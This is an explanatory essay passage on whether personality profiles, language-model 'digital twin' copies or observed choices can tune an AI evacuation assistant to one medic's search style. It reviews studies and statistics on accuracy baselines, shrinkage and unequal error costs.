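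One is that the retest is not quite the ceiling. Suppose the medic would accept a certain hospital on 80 percent of occasions. Two of her answers then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, but an AI that always accepts will agree with her 80 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.18. Participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues likewise made their usual choice more often than two of their answers matched. In general, a perfect model's error lies somewhere between half the retest error and all of it. For correlations, the retest figure is the reliability, and a perfect model could reach its square root. A retest correlation of 0.60 therefore allows a model to reach 0.77. (People who remember their first answers push the retest figure up, which works in the other direction.)

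The more serious problem is that the ratio starts from zero, and hardly any method scores zero. A fairer figure starts from what one could get without knowing anything about the person:

share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

### Two thousand people and their copies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the largest public dataset for making such copies, *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves, covering personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement. A fourth wave, two weeks after the third, repeated the experiments and a pricing study. They then gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict that person's answers to those 17 tasks.

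For a question with two options, accuracy is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a numerical answer, it is

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

When retested, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy. The copies reached 71.7 percent, a ratio of about 88 percent, but random guessing reached 59.2 percent, which would give a ratio of 72 percent. The copies closed 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and the retest. If the true ceiling were at the top of its possible range, about 91 percent, they would have closed only 40 percent. Toubia's team tried about a dozen versions with different models, formats and instructions, and all scored between 68 and 72 percent.

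Some of the copies' answers depended very little on the person. One task asks people to guess repeatedly which of two outcomes will come next, and the best strategy is to bet on the more likely one every time. All the copies did this, compared with about 30 percent of the people. (Psychologists also call this strategy "maximizing," so confusing it with the decision style of the same name would be another case of the jingle fallacy.) In another task, about 45 percent of people, but only 4 percent of the copies, refused a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death that would protect them from a flu with a 10 percent risk.

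The dataset also includes a maximizing questionnaire, the six-statement short form by Nenkov and colleagues. Participants answered it only once, in the third wave, so the data can't show its retest reliability. The fourth wave repeated only the experiments and the pricing study. If it had included the questionnaire, it could have provided a retest of maximizing on 2,058 people, compared with about 34 nurses in the Spanish study. Researchers could still use the data to check whether maximizing scores predict any of the choices people made. None of the ten notable correlations listed in the article involves maximizing.

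### The same people, 164 new outcomes

Random guessing is easy to beat, and an engineer without a profile of the medic would use a sensible default instead. A more useful baseline is therefore a model that has no information about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. Across 164 outcomes, the researchers compared each person's answers with those of a copy built on GPT-4.1.

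| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full copies improved on random answers by 0.119, but a model with no personal data improved on them by 0.105, or 88 percent as much. The small difference between the full copies and those given only demographic facts was not statistically significant. The full copies' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal data (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they were supposed to imitate (0.252).

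The correlations show a larger benefit from the personal data, more than doubling from the impersonal model to the full copy. But the full copy's correlation of 0.20 is still only 4 percent shared variance. By the formula used earlier for rival questionnaires, about 44 percent of people would be on the opposite side of the median from their own copy, compared with 50 percent by chance. Peng and colleagues compare the 0.20 correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

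Even the full copies' correlation of 0.197 may overstate how much they reflected each person. The impersonal model used the same description for everybody, so its correlation should have been zero. It was 0.080 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the wording shifted people's answers and the model's in the same direction. This effect probably accounts for some of the full copies' correlation too.

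### Accuracy and correlation

Accuracy measures how close the copy's answer is to the person's. If most people give similar answers, a model can be accurate by predicting the typical answer for everyone. Suppose answers on a scale from 1 to 7 follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. A model that always answers 5 is off by about one point on average and has an accuracy of 0.84, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two people. Correlation across people measures whether those who gave higher answers have copies that did too.

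Correlation and accuracy can improve independently. Suppose one medic would wait four minutes for a better hospital and her colleague would wait eight. An AI that waits six minutes for both is off by two minutes each time. A personalized AI that waits six for the first and ten for the second is off by just as much, but it puts the medics in the right order. Peng's team found a similar pattern in people's ratings of how little control they felt they had. Using the full copies instead of demographic facts alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

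Correlation across people is the first thing to check when tuning an AI to an individual, because it shows whether the profile contains any information about how that person differs from others. The engineers can correct the personalized AI above by taking two minutes off everybody's setting, but no uniform adjustment can fix an AI with a correlation of zero, because it wouldn't distinguish one medic from another. A high correlation is not enough, though. An AI that waited 60 minutes for the first medic and 64 for the second would rank them correctly but be useless to both, so the engineers also need to know how large the errors are after this correction.

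### The interviews

An earlier study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), had much more encouraging results. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, and the researchers gave the transcripts to a language model. The copies correctly predicted 69 percent of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants repeated 81 percent of their own answers two weeks later, so the copies' normalized accuracy was 0.85. Copies given only demographic facts scored 0.71.

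The correlations seemed better still, at 0.78 for personality traits and 0.66 for games about sharing money, compared with 0.20 in the later study. Much of that difference comes from how the correlations were calculated. As Peng's team points out, Park and colleagues calculated a correlation across questions for each person and then averaged over people, whereas Peng's team calculated a correlation across people for each question.

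Suppose that medics typically wait two minutes when a casualty is bleeding, six when he is stable and twelve when his injury is minor. An AI that uses these three numbers for every medic will correlate almost perfectly with each of them across casualties, even though it has no information about any individual medic and predicts the same wait for all of them with any one kind of casualty. The same can happen with personality scores. In the Twin-2K-500 data, people rated themselves at 4.0 out of 5 on agreeableness and 2.7 on neuroticism on average, so a copy that gave everyone the average scores would have roughly the right pattern for most people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls the correlation within a person "participant-profile correlation" and the correlation across people "item-level correlation". An engineer who reads that copies correlate with their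 originals at 0.7 should check which of the two was measured.

The accuracy figures don't have this problem. In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revised version of the study with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. It includes a comparison with a default that uses no model and gives everyone the most common answer to each question, which is the most important comparison here. The last column of the table shows the gap between that default and the retest.

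| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 0.44 | below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

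Dividing by the retest makes demographic facts look quite useful, at 0.76, when they are hardly better than no information. It also hides that the interviews closed half the gap between a common default and people's own consistency. That result is the best evidence in the literature on language-model copies that a rich description of a person can beat a common default by a wide margin.

The evidence is about survey answers, though, and an interview about someone's life and opinions often contains or implies her answers to a survey about life and opinions. The researchers dealt with the most obvious cases by checking the results without 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. In the games, which participants played for real money, the richer descriptions brought no gain, and the copies remained more rational than the people. (Park and two of his co-authors have since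 founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before that.)

### Stronger models and unusual people

The copies in the first two studies used models that are now old. Peng's team tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, but none did better than the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232.

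In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed twelve of the original Twin-2K-500 experiments. Different people saw different versions of a problem, so the researchers subtracted the average answer for each version. This removed the wording effect that had inflated the impersonal model's correlation in Peng's study. The median correlation between people and their copies was then 0.028.

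One of the experiments described the same options as either gains or losses. The wording shifted people's preferences by 0.76 standard deviations and the copies' by 0.94, so the copies reproduced the average effect fairly well. But the correlation between individuals and their copies was 0.003. The copies might therefore be good enough for studying how people in general react to wording, but they would not help an engineer who wants to know how one person differs from the rest.

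Nobody would expect a personality questionnaire to predict every bias, so Wang's team then looked for a fairer test. They used a study in which American Democrats and Republicans estimated how the other party saw them. A person's party is directly relevant to those estimates, and the correlations were higher. GPT-5.4 reached 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. In another family of models, the newer version did slightly worse than its predecessor (0.187 against 0.195).

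Copies also seem to be least accurate for people with unusual traits, who need them most. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. The model seems to have rated everybody as fairly open, which most of these users were. Another model, Gemma, had an error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. These are small or old models, and Facebook posts are much thinner material than a two-hour interview. Still, the medic is two standard deviations above average on maximizing, and a copy that drifts towards typical answers would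 lose the trait the engineers wanted to capture.

### Describing a trait and acting on it

Instead of having a model infer what someone is like, engineers could simply tell it that the medic is a maximizer. Di Cursi and colleagues tried something similar by giving models people's actual personality scores. GPT-4 was the best at producing questionnaire answers that matched those scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. But even if an AI answers a questionnaire as a maximizer would, it may not search through options the way a maximizer does.

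In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) measured the traits of twelve language models with questionnaires and the models' behaviour with tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a card game, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

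Telling the models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores (regression coefficient 3.95, p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67). Without such instructions, the models' questionnaire scores also predicted their behaviour poorly. Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the direction that research on humans would suggest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82 percent, was clearly above chance.

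The conclusion that models lack real traits may be too strong, because people's questionnaire answers also hardly agree with their task choices, as Frey and colleagues found for risk. A model that says it is agreeable but behaves much as before could be imitating people fairly well. Agreeable people can also keep their moral views when someone disagrees. For an engineer, however, the explanation matters less than the result that changing a model's self-description may not change its decisions.

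In the triage systems, instructions that described how to act did change the models' choices. "Keep contacting hospitals for ten minutes unless the casualty gets worse" is therefore likely to work better than "you are a maximizer who never settles for second best". The engineers can check by counting how many hospitals the AI contacts under each instruction. They should not ask the AI whether it maximizes, because its answer could change while its searching stays the same.

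### Poor use of the data, or too little in it

The weak match between people and their copies has two possible explanations. The language model may be using good data poorly, in which case better models or training will fix it. Or the answers may contain little information about new choices, in which case no model could predict those choices well from them.

Peng's team trained a conventional machine-learning method, XGBoost, separately on each of the 106 outcomes with the most participants. It had the same 500 answers as the copies, and it could also learn from up to 650 other people's answers to the question it was predicting, which the copies could not. Its average correlation still stayed below 0.29. XGBoost should have done far better if the personal data were rich and the language models were failing to use them.

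Even with this help, the trained method explained at most 8 percent of the variance, compared with about 5 percent for the best copies. The copies did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, even though the model behind them had seen none of the answers. Random error in people's answers doesn't explain the low figures by itself. If single answers had a reliability of only 0.5, a perfect model could still reach a correlation of 0.71, which is 50 percent of the variance.

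The test doesn't establish an upper limit. The method had only 650 people from which to learn which of the 500 answers matter, and a larger sample might have raised the correlation further. Other results suggest that language models leave some information unused. In Park's revised study, the fine-tuned Qwen model, though much smaller, predicted survey answers better than Claude Opus 5.5 did from interviews and surveys. Part of its advantage may have come from learning how people in general answer these questions. But fine-tuning did not help in Peng's study, and copies built from a summary a tenth as long did about as well as those with all the answers, as one would expect if most of the 500 answers had little bearing on the new questions.

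The larger part of the problem is probably that the profiles contain too little relevant information, at least in Twin-2K-500. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely the profile relates to the choice. Interviews and attitude surveys predicted other attitudes well. Knowing someone's party helped moderately with questions about the parties. Personality scores and similar measures were nearly useless for predicting how someone would respond to a puzzle about vaccines or lotteries. This pattern fits the evidence on situational specificity in people.

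A longer personality questionnaire for the medic would therefore probably add little, even with a much better model to read it. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, and cite work in which a model predicted later behaviour from a log of people's everyday computer use. An army could try this without building a full copy of anyone. It could give the same model two descriptions of each medic, one with her questionnaire answers and one with her last twenty evacuations, and see which better predicts how long she waits in the twenty-first.

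## When a noisy profile is better than a common default

A profile with very little information about a medic can still be worth using if the engineers don't rely on it too much. They gave the medic ten minutes, six more than the common default of four, because her maximizing score is two standard deviations above average and medics' search times have a standard deviation of three minutes. That treats the score as a perfect predictor of her search time. If the score is a weak predictor, ten minutes can be a worse guess than the default.

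### How far to move from four minutes

Let x be a medic's questionnaire score and y the time she would search on average, both measured in standard deviations from the average medic. Suppose that x and y correlate at r, and that the engineers set her AI to b × x, where b is a weight they choose. The squares of x and y both average 1 and their product averages r, so the average squared error is

average of (y − bx)² = 1 − 2br + b²

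The common default ignores the score (b = 0) and has an error of 1. Setting the AI straight to the score (b = 1) gives an error of 2 − 2r, which is below 1 only if r is greater than 0.5. Maximizing scales have hardly ever come near that correlation with behaviour. The error is smallest when b = r. It is then 1 − r², which can't exceed 1, so a score with this weight is never worse than the default on average.

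The table uses the correlations that Kokkoris found between general maximizing and wanting the best in services (0.26), consumer goods (0.38) and life decisions (0.41).

| r | Error with the default | Error with the full score | Error with r × score | The medic's setting with r × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.93 | 5.6 minutes |
| 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 6.3 minutes |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 6.5 minutes |

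At a correlation of 0.41, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error, converted to minutes) is 3.0 minutes with the default, 3.3 with the full score and 2.7 with the reduced weight. If scores and search times follow a bell curve, there is a 67 percent chance that this medic's search time would be closer to six and a half minutes than to four, and a 42 percent chance that it would be closer to ten than to four.

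For a medic with score x, the reduced weight lowers the expected squared error by r²x². A medic with an average score therefore gains nothing, and one who scores two standard deviations from the mean gains four times as much as medics do on average.

Even these gains are probably optimistic, because Kokkoris asked participants about their wishes and didn't time their searches. A medic's waits also vary from one evacuation to the next. If her waits in any two evacuations correlate at 0.30, as assumed before, the typical error in a single evacuation falls only from 5.5 to 5.3 minutes.

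### Kelley's formula

Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. The psychologist Truman Kelley applied the idea to test scores in the 1920s, with a formula for estimating a person's true score:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Someone with a very high score has probably had some error in her favour, so the best guess at her true score is closer to the average. At a reliability of 0.78, a medic who scored two standard deviations above average has an estimated true score 1.56 standard deviations above average.

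Kelley's formula corrects only for measurement error. Observed and true scores correlate at the square root of the reliability, here 0.88. If true scores matched search times exactly, r would be 0.88 and the medic's AI should search for 9.3 minutes. The actual r is far lower because wanting the best flat or holiday is only loosely related to holding out for a better hospital. Since r already reflects measurement error, engineers who multiply the score by r shouldn't also apply Kelley's correction.

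### When the engineers have the wrong r

The score is guaranteed to do no worse than the default only if the engineers know r for the decision at hand. If their estimate is off, the error formula shows that a weight of b still beats the default as long as b is less than 2r, so a weight of 0.41 helps if the true correlation is above about 0.21. If the true correlation is 0.15, the error is 1.05, and the army would have done better without the questionnaire.

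A pilot study may be inconclusive. With 100 medics and an observed correlation of 0.20, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.38. The engineers should therefore choose a cautious weight and check it on medics whose data they did not use to choose it.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, made this kind of check with people's ratings of chatbot answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants had rated enough answers to analyse. They estimated how much each person valued features such as length, shrank these personal weights towards the weights for everybody, and chose the amount of shrinkage using other participants. A model with no personal information predicted which of two answers a person preferred with 65.8 percent accuracy. Using the shrunken personal weights lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. The most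 useful kind of personal information raised it by 0.13 points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11.

The participants differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they liked long answers. But they had a median of six conversations each, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only about 0.02. Shrinkage kept this noise from doing much harm, but it couldn't supply the missing information. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports a similar result from PRISM. Its method recovered personal preferences that the researchers had planted in the data, but the personal terms did not reliably improve predictions of participants' real preferences.

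Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 of the original participants for *PRISM-X* and found a small benefit from personal data. Each person saw answers from four models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to the person's own earlier ratings won 31.8 percent of first choices, compared with 28.5 percent for a model tuned to everybody's ratings and 22.0 percent for an untuned model. So most of the improvement came from a better common default. For the army, a better default might allow less time when a casualty is bleeding, which requires no personal profiles.

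### When the relation bends

The formula for b also assumes that each extra point on the questionnaire goes with the same extra search time. That may not hold at the top of the scale, where most maximizing statements are least precise. If search times stopped rising one standard deviation above the average, the medic should get about the same setting as a colleague with a score of 1, or 5.2 minutes at a weight of 0.41. Engineers can check for this by grouping medics by score and comparing the groups' average search times, but they would need many high scorers, and only about one medic in forty scores as high as she does.

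A relation that changes direction is worse. Suppose moderate maximizers search longest and extreme ones give up early because they find deciding so unpleasant. An AI that assumed a straight-line relation would give the extreme ones more time when they should get less, and the overall correlation could still be positive.

### When one kind of error costs more

Squared error treats searching three minutes too long and three minutes too briefly as equally bad. They rarely are for a casualty. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, explain how unequal costs change a related decision, whether to send a patient to an emergency department. The patient should go whenever

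probability of an emergency > cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral is a probability of one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Two doctors can agree on the probability of an emergency and still disagree about the referral because they weigh the two errors differently.

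The same reasoning applies to minutes. Suppose each minute beyond the medic's own limit is five times as bad as each minute short of it. The engineers should then choose a time with only a one-in-six chance that she would have stopped sooner. With the estimate of 6.5 minutes and a typical error of 2.7, that time is 3.8 minutes. The common default also drops, from 4 minutes to 1.1. With the profile, she still gets longer than her colleagues, but less than the 4 minutes everyone got by default when a minute too long was no worse than a minute too short.

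The cost ratio can therefore matter more than the profile, and somebody has to choose it. When Yamin's team gave language models no ratio, the models still behaved as if they had one, and the implied ratio differed between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Any common default also reflects somebody's view of the costs. This strengthens the case for consulting the medic, though doing so doesn't require a personality questionnaire.

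### Watching her in the same kind of decision

Kelley's formula works for behaviour as well as for questionnaires. The army could record how long the medic waited in a few evacuations, compare her with colleagues in similar circumstances, and shrink her average towards theirs. The table shows the squared error that would remain in the estimate of her long-run average, as a fraction of the default's squared error. The columns use the two correlations between situations given earlier, 0.30 and the 0.14 from Newcomb's summer camp.

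| Information about the medic | Any two waits correlate at 0.30 | Any two waits correlate at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, r = 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 evacuation | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 2 evacuations | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 5 evacuations | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 20 evacuations | 0.10 | 0.23 |

One or two observed evacuations would be a better guide than the questionnaire, even if the questionnaire did as well as Kokkoris's best result. Suppose one person waited an average of 11 minutes over five evacuations, while her colleagues averaged 4. If people's waits correlate at 0.30 between evacuations, her average should get a weight of 0.68 and her colleagues' average 0.32, so the best setting for her is 8.8 minutes.

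Experiments on other kinds of judgment also suggest that a few observations of a person are enough to improve predictions about them. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people had judged things like faces, artworks and jokes. Using 20 of a person's attractiveness ratings raised the correlation between their predicted and actual ratings of other faces to 0.622, from 0.590 when the population average was used as the prediction. For artworks, the gain was about 0.09 with 20 ratings and 0.12 with 100.

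Most raters in the art data shared a leaning between abstract and figurative works, but 28 percent leaned the other way, so the average was wrong about which kind they preferred. This share was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks, so an army can't assume that a default that suits one unit will suit another.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with observed choices as ways to guide an AI that acts for a person. They had 267 Americans choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI, and then choose from 13 similar pairs. The AI matched 65 percent of the later choices with no information about the person, 71 percent with the written instructions, and 74 percent with the 13 earlier choices. With just two carefully selected earlier choices, it did as well as with the instructions.

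These conditions were favourable because the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones. Evacuations vary more and happen far less often. Observation also requires the medic to have made the decision before the AI takes over, so new recruits would still get the default. And the army would be recording what she did under whatever conditions she faced, including nights when the radio was broken.

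### Asking about the task at hand

The engineers could ask her directly instead of relying on inference. Before a shift, she could state the longest acceptable journey for each kind of injury and how long the AI may look for a better option. This would take her only a few minutes.

Specific requests seem more informative than general priorities. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. Their relative priorities among qualities like creativity and factual accuracy did not predict this.

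But people may not describe their own decisions well. Ellis and Huang also had an AI write instructions based on each participant's 13 choices. An AI following those instructions matched 73 percent of the later choices, two percentage points more than with the instructions participants wrote themselves. This suggests an easy way to combine the two, in which the AI drafts a rule from the medic's past evacuations and she corrects it.

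Engineers would still have to check that the AI follows the rule. When Yamin and colleagues stated cost ratios in plain language, the more capable models moved in the requested direction, though some did not move far enough. Smaller models without extra reasoning hardly responded.

### Learning her rules

A single time limit can't represent a medic who waits longer for some casualties than for others. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) try to learn such patterns as rules that a person could recognize as her own, using the kidney dilemmas from Boerstler's team.

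Their model works in two stages. It first converts each fact about a patient into points, using a separate learned rule for each fact. One person might give points for every extra year of life, while another only cares whether it is more than ten. The model then adds up each patient's points and turns the difference into a probability:

probability of choosing patient A = σ(total points for A − total points for B)

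where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the totals are equal. The points for one fact may also depend on another fact. For one participant, extra years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents, and having one dependent rather than none mattered much more than having two rather than one. For the medic, the same method could find that she gives up quickly when a casualty is bleeding and otherwise holds out for a surgeon.

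The model predicted people's choices with about 90 percent accuracy in both kidney studies. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each fact a fixed weight, scored 90 and 89 percent. The model's advantage is that a medic could read its rules and object to them. Cousins and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether users understand or trust the models.

The method needs a lot of data. Some participants had answered several hundred kidney questions, all about the same few facts. It also learns from choices between two known options, whereas the medic has to decide whether to keep looking for an option she hasn't seen. Engineers could adapt it by treating each minute as a choice between accepting the current hospital and searching for one more minute. But the choices within one evacuation are closely related, so ten of them would provide far less information than ten unrelated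 choices.

### Leaving the close calls to her

When the profile leaves a wide range of plausible settings, the AI can ask instead of guessing. At a correlation of 0.41, the estimate of the medic's usual limit is 6.5 minutes, with a typical error of 2.7 minutes, so her limit is probably between about four and nine minutes. The AI could reserve the hospital forty minutes away, search for four minutes without disturbing her, and then ask once whether to continue.

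Many people seem to like this division of work. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted an AI to do most of a task but leave consequential decisions or final approval to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming any.

Asking the person is worthwhile only if the expected harm from a wrong guess exceeds the harm from interrupting them. A medic who is busy treating a wound may prefer a mediocre decision to a question. DARPA also wanted systems that could act without a person approving each decision, which an AI that always asks could not do.

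The engineers also need to know why the range is wide. If it is wide because they have seen only three of her evacuations, it will narrow as they see more. If it is wide because she treats some casualties differently from others, the AI has to identify which kind of casualty it is dealing with, and it may be able to do that without asking her.

### Letting an old profile fade

Measuring again on a schedule costs time, and between measurements the profile gets older. Shrinkage offers a simple way to deal with this. If true scores correlate at s from one year to the next, the best weight for a score that is t years old is

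b = r × sᵗ

At the rate of change found for resistance to framing in older Swedes, where s was about 0.8, a weight of 0.41 falls to 0.26 after two years. The medic's setting then drops from 6.5 to 5.6 minutes, and it would keep moving towards the default until she was measured again. The falling weight protects her from an outdated profile, but it can't detect a sudden change after a bad case.

A yearly review of the current setting would take less effort than a new questionnaire. In *PRISM-X*, 92 percent of participants agreed that the preferences they had written two years earlier still described them, but 47 percent edited the text when given the chance. Their agreement doesn't prove that they would have written the same thing again, since it is easy to agree with one's own sensible-sounding words.

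### What she does and what she wants done for her

All these methods aim to reproduce what the medic would have decided herself, but she may want an AI to decide differently. For example, someone who spends an hour choosing a film may wish somebody else would pick one.

The best argument for copying a particular medic's decision style is that she could predict the AI. A medic who knows roughly what it will do can plan around it and notice when something has gone wrong. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. Their predictions were much closer to the average person's choice than to the chatbot's. If people expect an AI to choose as a person would, one that did so would surprise them less often. However, an AI that copied the average medic might be nearly as predictable to her as one that copied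 her own style.

Copying also makes it easier for her to take responsibility, as the senior officer in DARPA's example must. If a casualty dies on the way to the hospital that the AI chose, she can more easily defend a choice she would have made herself than an equally good one that followed an engineer's idea of reasonable search.

Some habits, however, are not worth copying. People with high maximizing scores also report more regret, and although nobody has shown that long searches cause it, the medic may well wish that she searched less. Other habits are errors. The Cousins model assumes that the order of two options doesn't affect the choice. A medic who tends to favour whichever hospital she heard from first would violate that assumption, and she would be unlikely to want the AI to preserve the tendency. Cousins and colleagues themselves ask whether a model that rules out such deviations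 matches how people decide or only an idealized version of it.

Copying can also reproduce limits that the AI doesn't have. Suppose it takes the medic two minutes to call a hospital, so she calls five in ten minutes. An AI might contact all twenty hospitals in the region within thirty seconds and have every answer a minute later. If it copied her ten minutes, it would keep the casualty waiting for no reason, and if it copied her five calls, it would ignore fifteen hospitals. What she presumably cares about is how much delay a shorter journey or a better surgeon is worth, and the AI can respect that trade-off while searching nothing like her. (When nobody knows which hospitals will answer, satisficing may still be the best rule for the AI.)

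*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally against treating someone's preferences as the target. It holds that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and that these preferences change with context and over time. A person's choices are therefore evidence of her values, and an AI that simply reproduces her choices can miss her reasons for them. The paper proposes aligning an AI with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant. On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume that preferences from one context apply in another. When a choice is truly hard, the assistant helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best.

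For the evacuation AI, this would mean starting with what makes a good evacuation officer and using the medic's choices to fill in what the role leaves open. If doctrine limits how long a bleeding casualty can wait, no profile should override that limit, but the AI could follow the medic's own trade-offs within it.

The proposal leaves open who sets the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would settle this by agreement among everyone affected, but DARPA chose triage because trusted experts disagree about it, so agreement may cover only the easy cases. The objection to matching preferences is weaker for narrow systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another, provided there is no sharp moral dilemma. Choosing between two acceptable hospitals may be that kind of task on a quiet day, but not when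 two casualties need the same bed.

### What people choose when researchers ask

No study seems to have asked people whether they want an AI to copy their own maximizing or satisficing. The closest evidence concerns values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors discussing everyday dilemmas. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. Participants chose the third advisor in 40 percent of cases and the first in 31 percent.

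The researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from a 21-item values questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do. If the questionnaire predicted choices poorly, the "opposite" advisor may often have recommended what the person already preferred. That would be a simpler explanation for the results than that many people want an advisor who shares their concerns but challenges their conclusion.

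When participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks, they no longer preferred the dissenting advisor to the fully matched one, and no advisor was a clear favourite. The share who refused any AI also rose, from 12 percent when it would only give advice to 38 percent when it would act for them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar reluctance to let AI act for them after a negotiation game. For next time, 107 people preferred an AI that advised them and 47 preferred one that negotiated for them, although the AI that negotiated had produced the best results.

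People also care about where the information comes from. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how acceptable they found six ways of personalizing an AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. Instructions written by the user averaged about 76, and the user's ratings of answers averaged about 73. Psychological characteristics, such as mood, personality traits and mental health, averaged about 50. A maximizing score would belong in that group, so medics might object to its use even if it predicted their decisions well.

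Their wishes are not a perfect guide either. Ellis and Huang let people choose between an AI that used their past choices and one that used their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the one that matched them better, which was not significantly more than chance. The medic may also be wrong about which AI decides as she does, but whether she wants such an AI is a separate question. Researchers could study it by showing medics records of their own searches, including how long each casualty waited and what the extra minutes gained. They could then ask whether the AI should search for as long as the medic did, for less time, or by a different rule.
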